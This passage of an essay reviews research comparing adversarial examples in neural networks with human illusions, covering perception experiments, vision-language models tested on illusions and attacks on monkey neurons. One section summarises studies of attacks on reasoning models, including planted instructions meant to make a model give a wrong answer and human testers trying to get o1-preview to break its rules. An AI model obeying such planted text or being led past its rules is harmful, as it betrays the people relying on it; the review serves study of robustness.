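For a targeted adversarial example, the attacker chooses a wrong label t in advance and needs f(i + δ) = t within the same limit. The size of the change is ‖δ‖ₚ, and p determines how it is measured. The usual measures are the number of altered values (p = 0), the total size of the alterations (p = 1), the straight-line distance between the images (p = 2) and the largest single alteration (p = ∞).

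The limit ε has to be small, since otherwise the attacker could swap one picture for another. Wichmann and Geirhos altered each pixel value in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of the brightness range and got a standard classifier, ResNet-50, to label it a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change of that size would make a person see a crocodile.

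They concede that, strictly speaking, nobody knows, and say they would love someone to prove them wrong. A convincing test would offer people only the answers "banana" and "crocodile", and let them look directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with ε = 0.01 and p = ∞. They are confident mainly because people recognise objects largely by shape, which such tiny changes can't alter much.

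They also list three kinds of image that other researchers have confused with adversarial examples:

- Hard images are ones that people or networks are likely to get wrong anyway. A popular set of difficult, unaltered photographs has the name "Natural Adversarial Examples", which Wichmann and Geirhos consider a mistake.
- Ambiguous images, such as the duck-rabbit, already belong to two categories. Adversarial examples worry researchers because attackers can start from any image, including a completely unambiguous one.
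- Visual illusions depend on very particular arrangements, such as the fragments in the Kanizsa triangle. If people did have adversarial examples, these might count as a new type of illusion, but no known illusion meets the definition of an adversarial example.

The conjecture is very likely true at a budget of 1%, but the lack of known counterexamples is only weak support for it. As Wichmann and Geirhos acknowledge, the usual methods of attack don't work on people, who provide no gradients and whose answers vary between occasions. The argument from shape is better evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone having searched for counterexamples.

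The exclusion of illusions is less secure. Suppose a viewer has to say whether two lines are equally long, the original picture shows two bare lines of equal length, and δ adds the eight Müller-Lyer fins. The fins change the viewer's answer from "same" to "different", although the lines are still equal. With p = ∞ this is the largest possible change, since some pixels go from white to black. But with p = 0 the change is small, because eight fins that are each 50 pixels long and 3 wide alter only 1,200 pixels of a 1,000 by 1,000 picture, or 0.12%. The illusion then seems to satisfy the formula. The case for treating illusions as a different kind of error therefore rests heavily on their lack of generality, since adding fins can't make people see bananas as a crocodile.

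### How rare are illusions?

The LessWrong post takes the opposite view from Wichmann and Geirhos. It describes illusions as out-of-distribution errors, or errors on inputs unlike those a system learned from. The brain learned from the everyday world to compress what reaches the eye into a summary of objects and their relations. That compression relies on assumptions, and a picture designed to violate them produces a wrong summary. The post questions whether we should want to remove all such errors. Autostereograms are flat printed patterns in which people can see depth, and a visual system that registered only the flat surface would miss the hidden shape.

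A commenter objected that attackers can produce seemingly arbitrary misclassifications in networks, whereas illusions are a small number of errors that are easy to interpret and usually easy to notice. Someone replied that most illusions work on only some people, much as some attacks work on only one network, and that people can move around a picture while most adversarial images stop working after a few transformations. They also claimed that adversarial inputs are mostly specific to one model, which is too strong, since attacks often transfer between networks. The commenter answered that transformations such as blurring seem to repair the average adversarial image but not the worst one. That seems right, because an attacker needs only the worst one.

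Research on speech provides much better evidence on rarity. In *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, Guan and Valiant (2019) studied the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes what people hear. If the sound is "baa" but the lips form "vaa", a listener may hear "vaa" or "gaa". They investigated how much ordinary speech an attacker could disrupt by pairing the unaltered sound with the wrong lip movements.

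They first tested pairs of speech sounds on 10 people and found ten consonants that listeners could mishear when shown the wrong lip movements, while vowels were hard to confuse. They then drew 200 words at random from the 10,000 most common in a collection of novels, weighted by frequency. Of these, 147 contained a vulnerable consonant. Twenty new listeners misheard 10.0% of those words from the sound alone and 24.8% with the misleading video, even though they could play each clip three times.

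To test sentences, Guan and Valiant sampled from *Little Women* and picked 32 that looked vulnerable. They showed the original and misleading videos to about 1,200 people online, who could watch each video only once. The error rate was 13.4% for the original videos and 32.8% for the misleading ones. Some people heard "I'll tell you some day" as "I'll tell you Sunday", and "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates". For 23 sentences, the misleading video raised the error rate by more than 10%. Guan and Valiant report this as 11.5% of the sample, which implies a sample of 200 sentences. But they also give the sample size as 300, in which case the figure would be 7.7%.

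Either figure is a lower bound, because Guan and Valiant tried only one kind of illusion and only on the sentences they expected to work. Illusions therefore aren't confined to a few famous examples, and the argument from rarity is weaker than it looks. It still has some force, because an attacker can turn a "b" into a "v" but can't make people hear an arbitrary sentence. Guan and Valiant also say that their clips are not, strictly speaking, the human analogue of adversarial examples, because a voice dubbed onto the wrong lips isn't extremely close to anything people normally encounter. Listeners also have a good reason for making the error. They combine what they hear with lip movements, which are normally reliable evidence about speech, and the attacker has falsified one of the two sources.

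### Knowing and seeing

The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, and the McGurk effect persists in people who know the audio is dubbed. Psychologists call this cognitive impenetrability, meaning that knowing about the illusion doesn't change what a person sees or hears.

A percept is how something looks, while a concept is what a person applies in judging what it is. Someone who says "they look unequal, but they are the same length" has a mistaken percept but applies the concept of length correctly. They can do this because they have several ways of applying the concept, such as using a ruler, covering the fins, or looking from another angle. In the checker shadow illusion, covering everything except the two squares should make them look the same.

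Illusions are hard to use as evidence that human concepts are fragile, because in a typical illusion perception fails but the person's concept is good enough to expose the error. To show that a concept is fragile, we would need a case where people kept making the wrong judgement after they had checked. But people check only if they suspect something, and someone who has never heard of the Müller-Lyer illusion has no reason to measure the lines. Checking also takes time, so experiments that show altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second are a different test.

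An ordinary image classifier processes a picture once and gives one answer. It has no separate way to report that the picture looks like a gibbon but is a panda, so we can't easily tell whether its error lies in the percept or the concept. A vision-language model that reasons in text before answering might make that distinction. If more reasoning let it correct its answer about an altered picture, its error would be much more like an illusion.

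### Does longer reasoning make networks more robust?

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that giving the company's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini more computation to reason with before answering often made them more resistant to text attacks, without adversarial training. In some tasks, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker could fill with any text that might get it to answer, for example, 42 instead. For any fixed effort by the attacker, the success rate tended towards zero as the reasoning grew longer. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get o1-preview to break its rules at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, though the three levels in between hardly differed. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help where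 the rules were ambiguous, as with information that has both harmful and harmless uses.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 12 openly available models. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to about 75%. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed. Longer reasoning was also more likely to contain the forbidden material, which matters if an attacker can read the reasoning.

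Pictures are the closer comparison with illusions, and the gains on them were small. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range. They report that accuracy consistently improved with more reasoning. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) describe the same result as a fall in the attack's success rate from 46% to 39%, before it levelled off. Accuracy on the unaltered photographs also rose, so part of the gain may come from better recognition in general.

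McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can already get useful information from the altered picture. They tested three related models on 200 of these photographs, each with 30 possible answers, and either asked for an immediate answer or let the model reason in text first.

| Model | Adversarial training of its vision | Accuracy on unaltered photographs, without and with reasoning | Accuracy on altered photographs, without and with reasoning |
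| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5%, 82.0% | 38.0%, 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5%, 71.0% | 56.0%, 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0%, 72.5% | 62.0%, 73.0% |

On altered photographs, only the two adversarially trained models made statistically significant gains by the researchers' standard. The model without adversarial training still gained 6.5 points, so these three results alone support their hypothesis only modestly. But two much larger models without this training also gained little. On a harder version of the task, Llama 3.2 Vision 90B went from 27.0% to 27.5%, and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B from 13.0% to 18.0%.

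In one example, researchers gave a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, an altered photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a distinctive snout. Its reasoning mentioned the snout four times but described it as absent, and its answer was wrong. After the researchers adversarially trained the model's vision encoder, its reasoning noted the snout 28 times. The original model seems to have had the right concept of a weevil but wrong information about what was in the picture, so its error looks more like a misperception than an alien concept, though this is only one picture.

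Other ways of reasoning about images haven't done better. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) found that reasoning with visual steps made answers more accurate but also more sensitive to altered images. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a case in which a model could zoom in on parts of a picture and highlight them, roughly as a suspicious person would, but still failed to recover from a nearly invisible change. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) compared three robot-control models. The one that reasoned by repeatedly refining its internal numbers was the least robust, and its success rate fell to 0% under a ten-step gradient attack. The comparison included only one model of each type, so other differences between them could explain that result.

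At present, longer reasoning helps a model with an altered picture less than a ruler helps a person with an illusion. The ruler gives the person a new measurement that the fins don't affect. A model that reasons for longer usually goes back to the same encoding of the picture, and if the attack has corrupted that encoding, more reasoning won't restore what is missing. The failure to recover is therefore weak evidence of alien concepts, though it does show that these models lack a protection that people have.

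### Do vision-language models have human illusions?

If a network made the same errors as people on illusions, that would suggest it processes pictures in a similar way. But famous illusions appear in the training data with their explanations, so a model may just recognise the figure and repeat what people say about it.

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) exposed this problem by using pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain no trick, such as an ordinary duck, or Müller-Lyer arrows with shafts of obviously different lengths. He tested eight models on ten illusions and their harmless counterparts. The three that best recognised the real illusions, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, also called most of the harmless pictures illusions. Ullman allows that a person who knows the checker shadow illusion might glance at the harmless version and say that the squares match, but that person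 would see the mistake on a closer look.

The problem persisted in later models. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 27 classic illusions and on versions with the lines or shades changed so that the usual answer was wrong. A model scored only if it correctly answered both a question such as "are they the same?" and its opposite. GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the originals and 4.45% on the changed versions. With the misleading surroundings removed, its scores were 96.55% and 52.24%, so poor perception explains only part of the drop. Most models kept giving the familiar answer even when the change was large enough for people to detect it about 95% of the time.

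Sun and colleagues then told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's score on the changed pictures rose by about 64 points, which they take as a sign that it could detect the differences. But its score on the originals fell by about 84 points. A model that switched from nearly always answering "same" to usually answering "different" would produce much the same pattern, so the instruction may have changed GPT-5's default answer rather than made it compare the pictures more carefully.

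The models also differed from one another. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the changed illusions (50.66%) than on the originals (45.52%). The smaller Qwen models seemed to have trouble with the pictures whether or not they contained an illusion.

More recent models show some signs of a genuine effect. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on newly drawn versions of 25 illusions, versions in which the misleading elements favoured the opposite answer, and controls without those elements. Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked which line was actually longer. But when the models were told that the lines were equal and asked which looked longer, they gave the illusory answer in 71% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and whether it could reason first.

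That resembles a person who has measured the lines and still sees them as unequal. The wording may have encouraged this answer, since "even so, which line looks longer?" prompts the model to pick one. Watanabe's reversed pictures help rule out a habit of answering "top" or "left". When Sonnet could reason first and picked a side, it picked the one the illusion predicted 85% of the time, even as reversing the picture moved that side. The effect depended on the picture for 16 of the 25 illusions. Haiku without reasoning was close to chance.

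The models also made errors that people don't make. They reported a triangle in at least 90% of answers about a Kanizsa figure whose fragments faced the wrong way to form one, and they reported movement in two patterns altered so that they should look still. They seem to have judged those figures by their general shape, as in Ullman's tests. Their answers about the rotating snakes, a still picture that seems to turn, were only partly like people's. The models said that a control version, which looks still to people, was rotating, but on the real illusion Sonnet with reasoning almost always named the direction of rotation that the order of light and dark predicted.

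Watanabe doesn't claim that the models see as people do. He tested no people, and he notes that the models may have learned how people describe such figures instead of having anything like the percept. His results also don't show that newer models have overcome the weakness that Sun and colleagues found. Sonnet detected real differences of 10% almost perfectly, but only in pictures without the misleading elements, while GPT-5 failed when a real difference and a familiar illusion appeared together. People can usually tell when Müller-Lyer lines are obviously unequal, despite the fins. A model that can't has learned the standard answer to an illusion but not how to recognize when that answer no longer applies.

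## Do images altered to fool networks also sway people?

The reverse experiment is to make images that fool networks and show them to people. If people and networks relied on entirely different features, a perturbation aimed at a network should affect people no more than other noise of the same size and texture. Researchers have tested this with slightly altered photographs and abstract patterns that networks label as familiar objects.

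### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used photographs of dogs and cats, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. They couldn't compute a gradient for a brain, so they relied on transfer, attacking ten networks at once because an example that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They put a model of the retina in front of each network, which blurs the picture away from the centre of gaze as the eye does. This kept the attack from relying on detail that people can't see.

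Thirty-eight people took part. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of a random high-contrast pattern, and the participant pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". At that speed people make some mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small effect can show up in their accuracy. The alterations could change each pixel by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, which is four times the usual limit on CIFAR-10 and large enough to notice.

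Any noise might make a picture harder to recognise, so Elsayed and colleagues also showed each photograph with its perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped perturbation has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks they had not used to build the attack, flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of answers, while the unflipped ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

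People made more mistakes with the real perturbation than with the flipped control. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, later analysed the same data and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). With cats and dogs, only 22 of 35 participants were less accurate on the real perturbation than on the control.

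The real perturbation could still do more harm just because it covers the parts that matter, such as a dog's snout. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added a condition with no correct answer. A participant might see an aeroplane, altered so that networks would call it a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". The perturbation budget was 40. For all three pairs of categories, people chose the attack's target significantly more than half the time. Noise that merely hid the aeroplane wouldn't favour "dog" over "cat", so this is better evidence that the perturbation carries some information about dogs that people can use. The bias was significant only when people answered quickly.

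Elsayed and colleagues concluded that their attack fools people who have little time but not people with unlimited time. They offered two explanations. Feedback connections in the brain, which these networks lack, may make people more robust once they have time to use them. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that searching on networks of this type can't reveal.

The time limit may matter less than first thought. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test online with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the real perturbation and 8.9% with the control. They acknowledge that a perturbation this large may have hidden part of the animal.

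### Pairs of photographs, with no time limit

For their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They attacked six networks at once and made the perturbations survive rotation, scaling and shifting, since participants at home would view them from different distances and angles. Each participant saw two altered versions of the same photograph and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant chose. Everyone answered 96 such questions, plus eight with an obvious answer to check their attention.

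The researchers ran this in three designs. Using cats as the example, they were as follows, where the bias is the percentage of answers in the attack's direction minus 50, averaged over the four budgets:

| Photograph | The two versions | Participants | Bias (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cat | One altered to look more like a cat to networks, one to look less like a cat | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
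| Something else | One altered towards "cat", one with the same perturbation flipped left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Something else | One altered towards "cat", one towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

Each design has a weakness that another addresses. In the first, the attack might just sharpen one cat and blur the other. The second matches the two perturbations in size and texture, but the real perturbation was more visible as a distortion, so people might have chosen it because it looked odd. A further control experiment indicated that this was not why they chose it.

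The third design seems the most convincing. For the same pairs of pictures, participants answered "which looks more cat-like?" in some blocks and "which looks more truck-like?" in others. Someone who always chose the sharper or stranger picture would match the attack's intended answer on one question but not the other, and so would average 50%. The drawback is that the task is bizarre, such as deciding which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

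The bias grew with the budget. At a budget of 2, people in the third design chose in the attack's direction 52% of the time, or 2 points above chance. If the average over all four budgets was about 6 points above chance, the other three averaged about 7. In each design, the bias was reliably above chance for all four target categories, so the result doesn't depend on a single category.

The evidence comes from one research group. All seven people who wrote the 2018 study also co-wrote the 2023 one, and no one else seems to have done a direct replication. The sample sizes and the variety of controls make a false positive unlikely, but an independent team might well find a different effect size.

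### How much is two points over chance?

Suppose that on a fraction s of trials the perturbation decides the answer, and that on the rest people guess at random. The share of answers in the attack's direction is then:

share = s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.5 + s/2

A share of 52% gives s = 0.04, so the perturbation decides 4 answers in 100. Veerabadran and colleagues ran the same two-way choice on a network they hadn't used to build the attack. Its share was 85.3%, which gives s = 0.706, or about 71 answers in 100. By this measure, the network is about 18 times as sensitive as people at the same perturbation budget, when the attacker has no access to the internals of either. An attacker with access to a network's parameters can usually push s close to 1, which would make the ratio about 25.

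The effect takes far more answers to detect in people than in the network. With random guessing over n trials, the share of answers favoring one option typically differs from 50% by 0.5/√n. A 2-point bias is twice that size at 2,500 answers, while the network's 35.3-point bias reaches that threshold at 8. Nobody could discover the human effect by looking at a few altered pictures, which helps explain why researchers assumed for years that it didn't exist.

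Inattention makes the human figure too low, since a participant who isn't looking scores 50%. But it can't explain much of the gap. Even if people ignored the pictures on half of all trials, the share on the other half would be only 54%.

In a talk about this work, co-author Sohl-Dickstein said the bias was 2 to 3% at a budget of 2. He also asked the audience which of two pictures looked more like a cat, and estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the one altered towards "cat". That is a split of 60 to 40, far more than the experiments found. The show of hands is a nice demonstration, but it gives a poor estimate of the effect because it used only one pair of pictures and people could see each other's hands.

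A more important difference is that the people in these pair experiments made no mistake, because there is no wrong answer to which omelette is more like a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed altered pictures one at a time and asked what they were, people made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) reports a similar result for newer attacks. Three people judged each of 5,400 attacked pictures, choosing among the true subject, the attack's target and two other options, and they picked the true subject at least 99.7% of the time. This test was meant to check that the attacks had left the subject intact, and it would probably miss a small bias because the true subject is so obvious.

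The evidence therefore doesn't refute Wichmann and Geirhos's crocodile conjecture. A change of 2 out of 255 is within their 1% limit, but a person can find one picture of bananas very slightly more crocodile-like than another without seeing a crocodile.

### Why would the perturbations affect people at all?

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to "higher-order" statistics of natural images, which are regularities that involve many pixels together, such as the way edges continue along a contour, rather than simple properties like average brightness. On this account, both people and networks learn these regularities from the world or from photographs of it, and the attack exploits them.

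The researchers' main argument is that the effect can't be explained by networks sharing the brain's wiring. They compared convolutional networks, whose small local filters loosely imitate the visual cortex, with self-attention networks, which cut a picture into patches and let every patch influence every other. The brain isn't known to do anything like the latter. Yet perturbations from both types biased people, by about 1.5 points for convolutional networks and 2.5 for self-attention networks, and the difference wasn't statistically reliable.

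When 396 people compared the two types of perturbation directly, at a budget of 16, they clearly preferred those from the self-attention networks as examples of the target. These perturbations had more structure along the edges of objects, but the difference in edge strength only weakly predicted individual choices (rank correlation 0.16).

So brain-like wiring probably isn't the main cause, but it is harder to conclude that shared image statistics are. Both types of network learned from the same photographs with the same human-chosen labels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of how people sorted them. Also, the pictures that most strongly affected a held-out network were only slightly more likely to affect people, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29 depending on the design.

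The effect on people probably also depends on how the attack was built. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that altered cats looked markedly less like dogs when the attack targeted fewer networks. A perturbation that has to fool many networks, at many angles, can't rely on the quirks of one network, so it may look more like a faint drawing of the target. The measured effect on people is therefore an estimate for attacks designed to transfer between networks. The original panda perturbation, computed on a single network, would presumably have less effect.

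### Can people read nonsense pictures as networks do?

Shalizi's evidence that networks sort images very differently from us included nonsense pictures that networks confidently label as, for example, "baseball" or "bagel". Zhou and Firestone (2019) challenged this evidence in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* by showing such pictures to 1,800 people online. In most of their eight experiments, they told participants that a machine had labelled the pictures and asked them to guess its answer. Each picture stayed on the screen until the participant responded.

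People chose between the machine's label and one random alternative for each of 48 abstract patterns, and they picked the machine's label 74% of the time. They also did better than chance on pictures resembling television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and three-dimensional objects with a misleading surface texture. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a fairly reliable guide to how a machine will misclassify a picture.

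Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported the percentage of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated how often the average participant agreed with it.

| Pictures and answer options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
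| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns: 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: match one of 8 pictures to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: 9 options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
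| Photographs with a noise patch: 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading texture: 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most with 48 labels. Over 48 trials, a participant who guesses at random will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those who had exactly one. Someone guessing at random has a 26% chance of two or more matches and a 37% chance of exactly one, so about 45% of random guessers would count as agreeing. The 88% is well above that, so the agreement is real, but none of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on half of the pictures.

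A few pictures accounted for much of the agreement. The one the network labelled "chain-link fence" does look like a chain-link fence. Agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 pictures, and for about three quarters of all 48, the most popular human answer differed from the network's.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In one, they varied the answer options for ten of the abstract patterns. The network had labelled a picture of a glowing orange curve "volcano", which is easy to guess when the alternatives are random but not when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all involve a glowing orange curve. With four options and 100 participants in each group, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were plausible, where chance is 25%.

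The researchers picked the plausible alternatives by eye to suit each picture, so the second figure is closer to a worst case than a typical one. But the network had the same alternatives among its 1,000 labels and was still over 99% confident. An orange curve that only narrows the options for a person was enough for the network to settle on one label.

Changing the pictures had an equally large effect. When Dujmović and colleagues replaced the patterns with others that the network labeled the same way with equal confidence, agreement could fall from far above chance to below it. They also made new static-like pictures. People matched these to the network's labels no better than chance overall, and they did not reliably beat chance on any single picture. Zhou and Firestone had found some agreement on static, but they used only eight pictures, and some of those contain a small central shape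 that a careful viewer can make out.

The last of these experiments bears most directly on the earlier argument about transfer. Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 pictures that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks picked at random agreed on a picture more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time when the choices included plausible alternatives. People agreed with one another more than they agreed with the networks. In the earlier argument, this pattern counted as evidence for alien concepts.

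### Guessing a label and seeing an object

Even high agreement with the network's labels would not have shown that people see the pictures as those objects. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, and can guess that somebody else would say "dog". Zhou and Firestone also draw this distinction. They think it unlikely that their participants recognised most of the pictures, and they note that people probably couldn't name the targets without some idea of the options.

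The "What is this?" experiment tried to address part of this problem by not mentioning the machine. Agreement hardly changed, so people weren't relying on a special theory about how machines think. But they still had to pick one of 48 labels and couldn't answer that the picture showed nothing.

Zhou and Firestone reply that the network can't either. An ordinary classifier has to spread its confidence over a fixed list of labels, so 99% for "baseball" means only that "baseball" scores far higher than the other labels. The network might not choose "baseball" if it had some other way to answer. This is a good reason not to read too much into the confidence figure, but it doesn't explain why people, with a much shorter list, spread their answers over many labels while the network puts nearly all its confidence on one.

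The nonsense pictures probably include both kinds of error. One that a network labels "baseball" has rows of red marks like the stitching on a real ball. People can see why a system might choose that label, as one would expect from an imperfect concept that gives too much weight to stitching. The static that people matched at chance fits an alien concept better, because people can't find anything in it even when they know the label.

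Zhou and Firestone suspect that some attacks are unreadable to people only because human eyesight is limited. They doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even when choosing between just two labels, and think this might be weak evidence about the concept of a panda. Dujmović and colleagues answer that eyesight can't be the main explanation, since networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes, and people see those changes clearly and ignore them.

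### Does the brain register what the person doesn't report?

A perturbation might affect the brain without changing what people say. Han, Yoon and colleagues looked for this in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks and humans* (2019), using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Fourteen people viewed 48 pictures of human faces, animal faces, natural objects and artificial objects for 300 milliseconds each. They saw the pictures unaltered, with random noise, and after two white-box attacks on the network VGG19 with a perturbation budget of 48. Both attacks were designed to make the network label the pictures "gibbon".

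The participants pressed a button when a picture belonged to the same category, living or non-living, as the one before. Their accuracy was 97.5% on unaltered pictures, 97.7% and 96.6% on the attacked ones, and 99.2% on those with random noise, and the differences weren't significant. Many errors wouldn't have affected these scores, though, because half of the pictures were faces of people or animals, and anyone who mistook one for a gibbon would still have classed it as living.

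Han and colleagues measured how different the responses to each pair of pictures were, which gave a 48 by 48 table for each brain area and each layer of the network. They then compared the brain tables with the network tables. In several visual areas, the tables for attacked pictures had a small but significant correlation with the network's table for unaltered pictures, while the tables for unaltered pictures and random noise did not. Han and colleagues suggest that early visual areas represent adversarial noise differently from other noise and that a later stage corrects for it.

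This is weak evidence. The measurements were noisy because only 14 people took part. The direction of the result is also puzzling, because one would expect the brain's response to unaltered pictures to best match the network's response to the same pictures. Six years later, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) still described the effect of such targeted noise on the brain areas it studied as unknown.

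### What weak transfer is evidence for

The experiments with pairs of photographs show that people respond to some of what the networks follow. They respond in the direction the networks predict, even with no time limit and when the changes are small enough that they would normally dismiss them as noise. The inference to alien concepts is therefore too strong in concluding that people neither share nor recognise whatever the network follows.

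But two systems can share a sensitivity and still have very different concepts. Suppose two teachers are influenced by neat handwriting when they mark essays, and it decides 4 marks in 100 for one and 71 for the other. An experiment could show that handwriting sways both in the same direction, but it wouldn't show that they have the same idea of a good essay. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, make the general point that transfer can come from a partial correspondence between two systems, so it doesn't establish that they draw category boundaries in the same place.

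In the earlier worked example, finding a real but weak effect on people lowered the probability of alien concepts from 75% to 59%. The evidence now favours such an effect, at least for attacks built to transfer. This gives some support to the view that networks have imperfect concepts rather than alien ones, but it doesn't show that people are fragile in the way networks are, since the attacks that change a network's answer almost never change a person's.

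That may be because the attackers used the wrong kind of network to find their perturbations. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, found that small perturbations generated with ordinary networks left people's category judgments "highly stable", while perturbations of the same size generated with robust networks strongly disrupted them.

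## How easily is vision fooled when the attack is aimed at a brain?

The attacks in the previous experiments were built using networks that label photographs, so they worked on people only as far as those networks happened to resemble human vision. Attacking a brain directly would require its gradient, which nobody can compute, so neuroscientists use a network as a stand-in for the brain.

Researchers record how an animal's neurons respond to many pictures and train a network to predict those responses. They run an ordinary gradient attack on that network and show the altered pictures to the animal. Researchers can rarely record from electrodes in human brains, so experiments on people instead attack a robust network trained on photographs and not fitted to neural recordings.

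The stand-in used to design this kind of attack may be a poor model of the brain, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the brain is robust. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the brain's sensitivity, because a better stand-in might yield a more effective change.

### Measuring the size of a change

To compare a per-pixel limit, such as 8/255, with a limit on the total (Euclidean) change, one has to convert between them. The total is:

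‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_D²)

Here δ₁ is the change to the first brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the number of values in the picture. If every value changes by the full per-pixel limit ε, the total is ε√D. With a limit of 8/255, the total can reach about 1.7 for a 32 by 32 colour picture, which has 3,072 values, and about 12.2 for a 224 by 224 colour picture, which has 150,528. Comparing the two totals directly would make the second attack seem seven times as strong.

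The conversion gives the largest total that a per-pixel limit allows, but a limit on the total doesn't cap the change to any one pixel, so two changes with the same total can look very different. On the small picture, a total of 1.7 could mean changing every value by 8 brightness levels or turning a single pixel from black to white. On the larger one, a total of 30 could mean changing every value by about 20 levels or turning 300 pixels from black to white. All the totals below are for 224 by 224 colour pictures.

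### A monkey's neurons

The monkey experiment that LessWrong commenters argued about is the clearest example of the method. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* ones, Guo and colleagues used electrodes to study 21 sites in one monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. Each site can pick up signals from several nearby neurons.

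Their stand-in was a robust ResNet-50 with one output for each site. Over six days, they repeatedly attacked the stand-in, showed the monkey the original and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each, and retrained the stand-in on the responses. At a total budget of 1, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

Guo and colleagues defined the sensitivity of a site as:

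sensitivity = average over pictures of max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ

Here r(x) is the site's response to picture x, the maximum is over all changes δ within the budget, and σ is how much the response normally varies from picture to picture. Dividing by σ lets us use the same measure for neurons and for the units in a network's second-to-last layer.

Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 shifted by more than ten times their normal variation, and the monkey's sites were about a tenth as sensitive. The common view that biological vision is more robust held against this network but not against two robust networks, whose units were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites. The comparison also favored the monkey, because the researchers attacked the networks with full access to their parameters and kept the best of 100 attempts per picture. A better attack on the monkey could only have increased the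 sensitivity they measured in its neurons.

The attack could also reverse a site's preferences. Guo and colleagues took pictures from the category that a site responded to least and altered them to raise its response. On average, a total change of about 4 was enough to match the response to the site's preferred category. At a total change of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category. The altered pictures usually still didn't look like the preferred category to the researchers.

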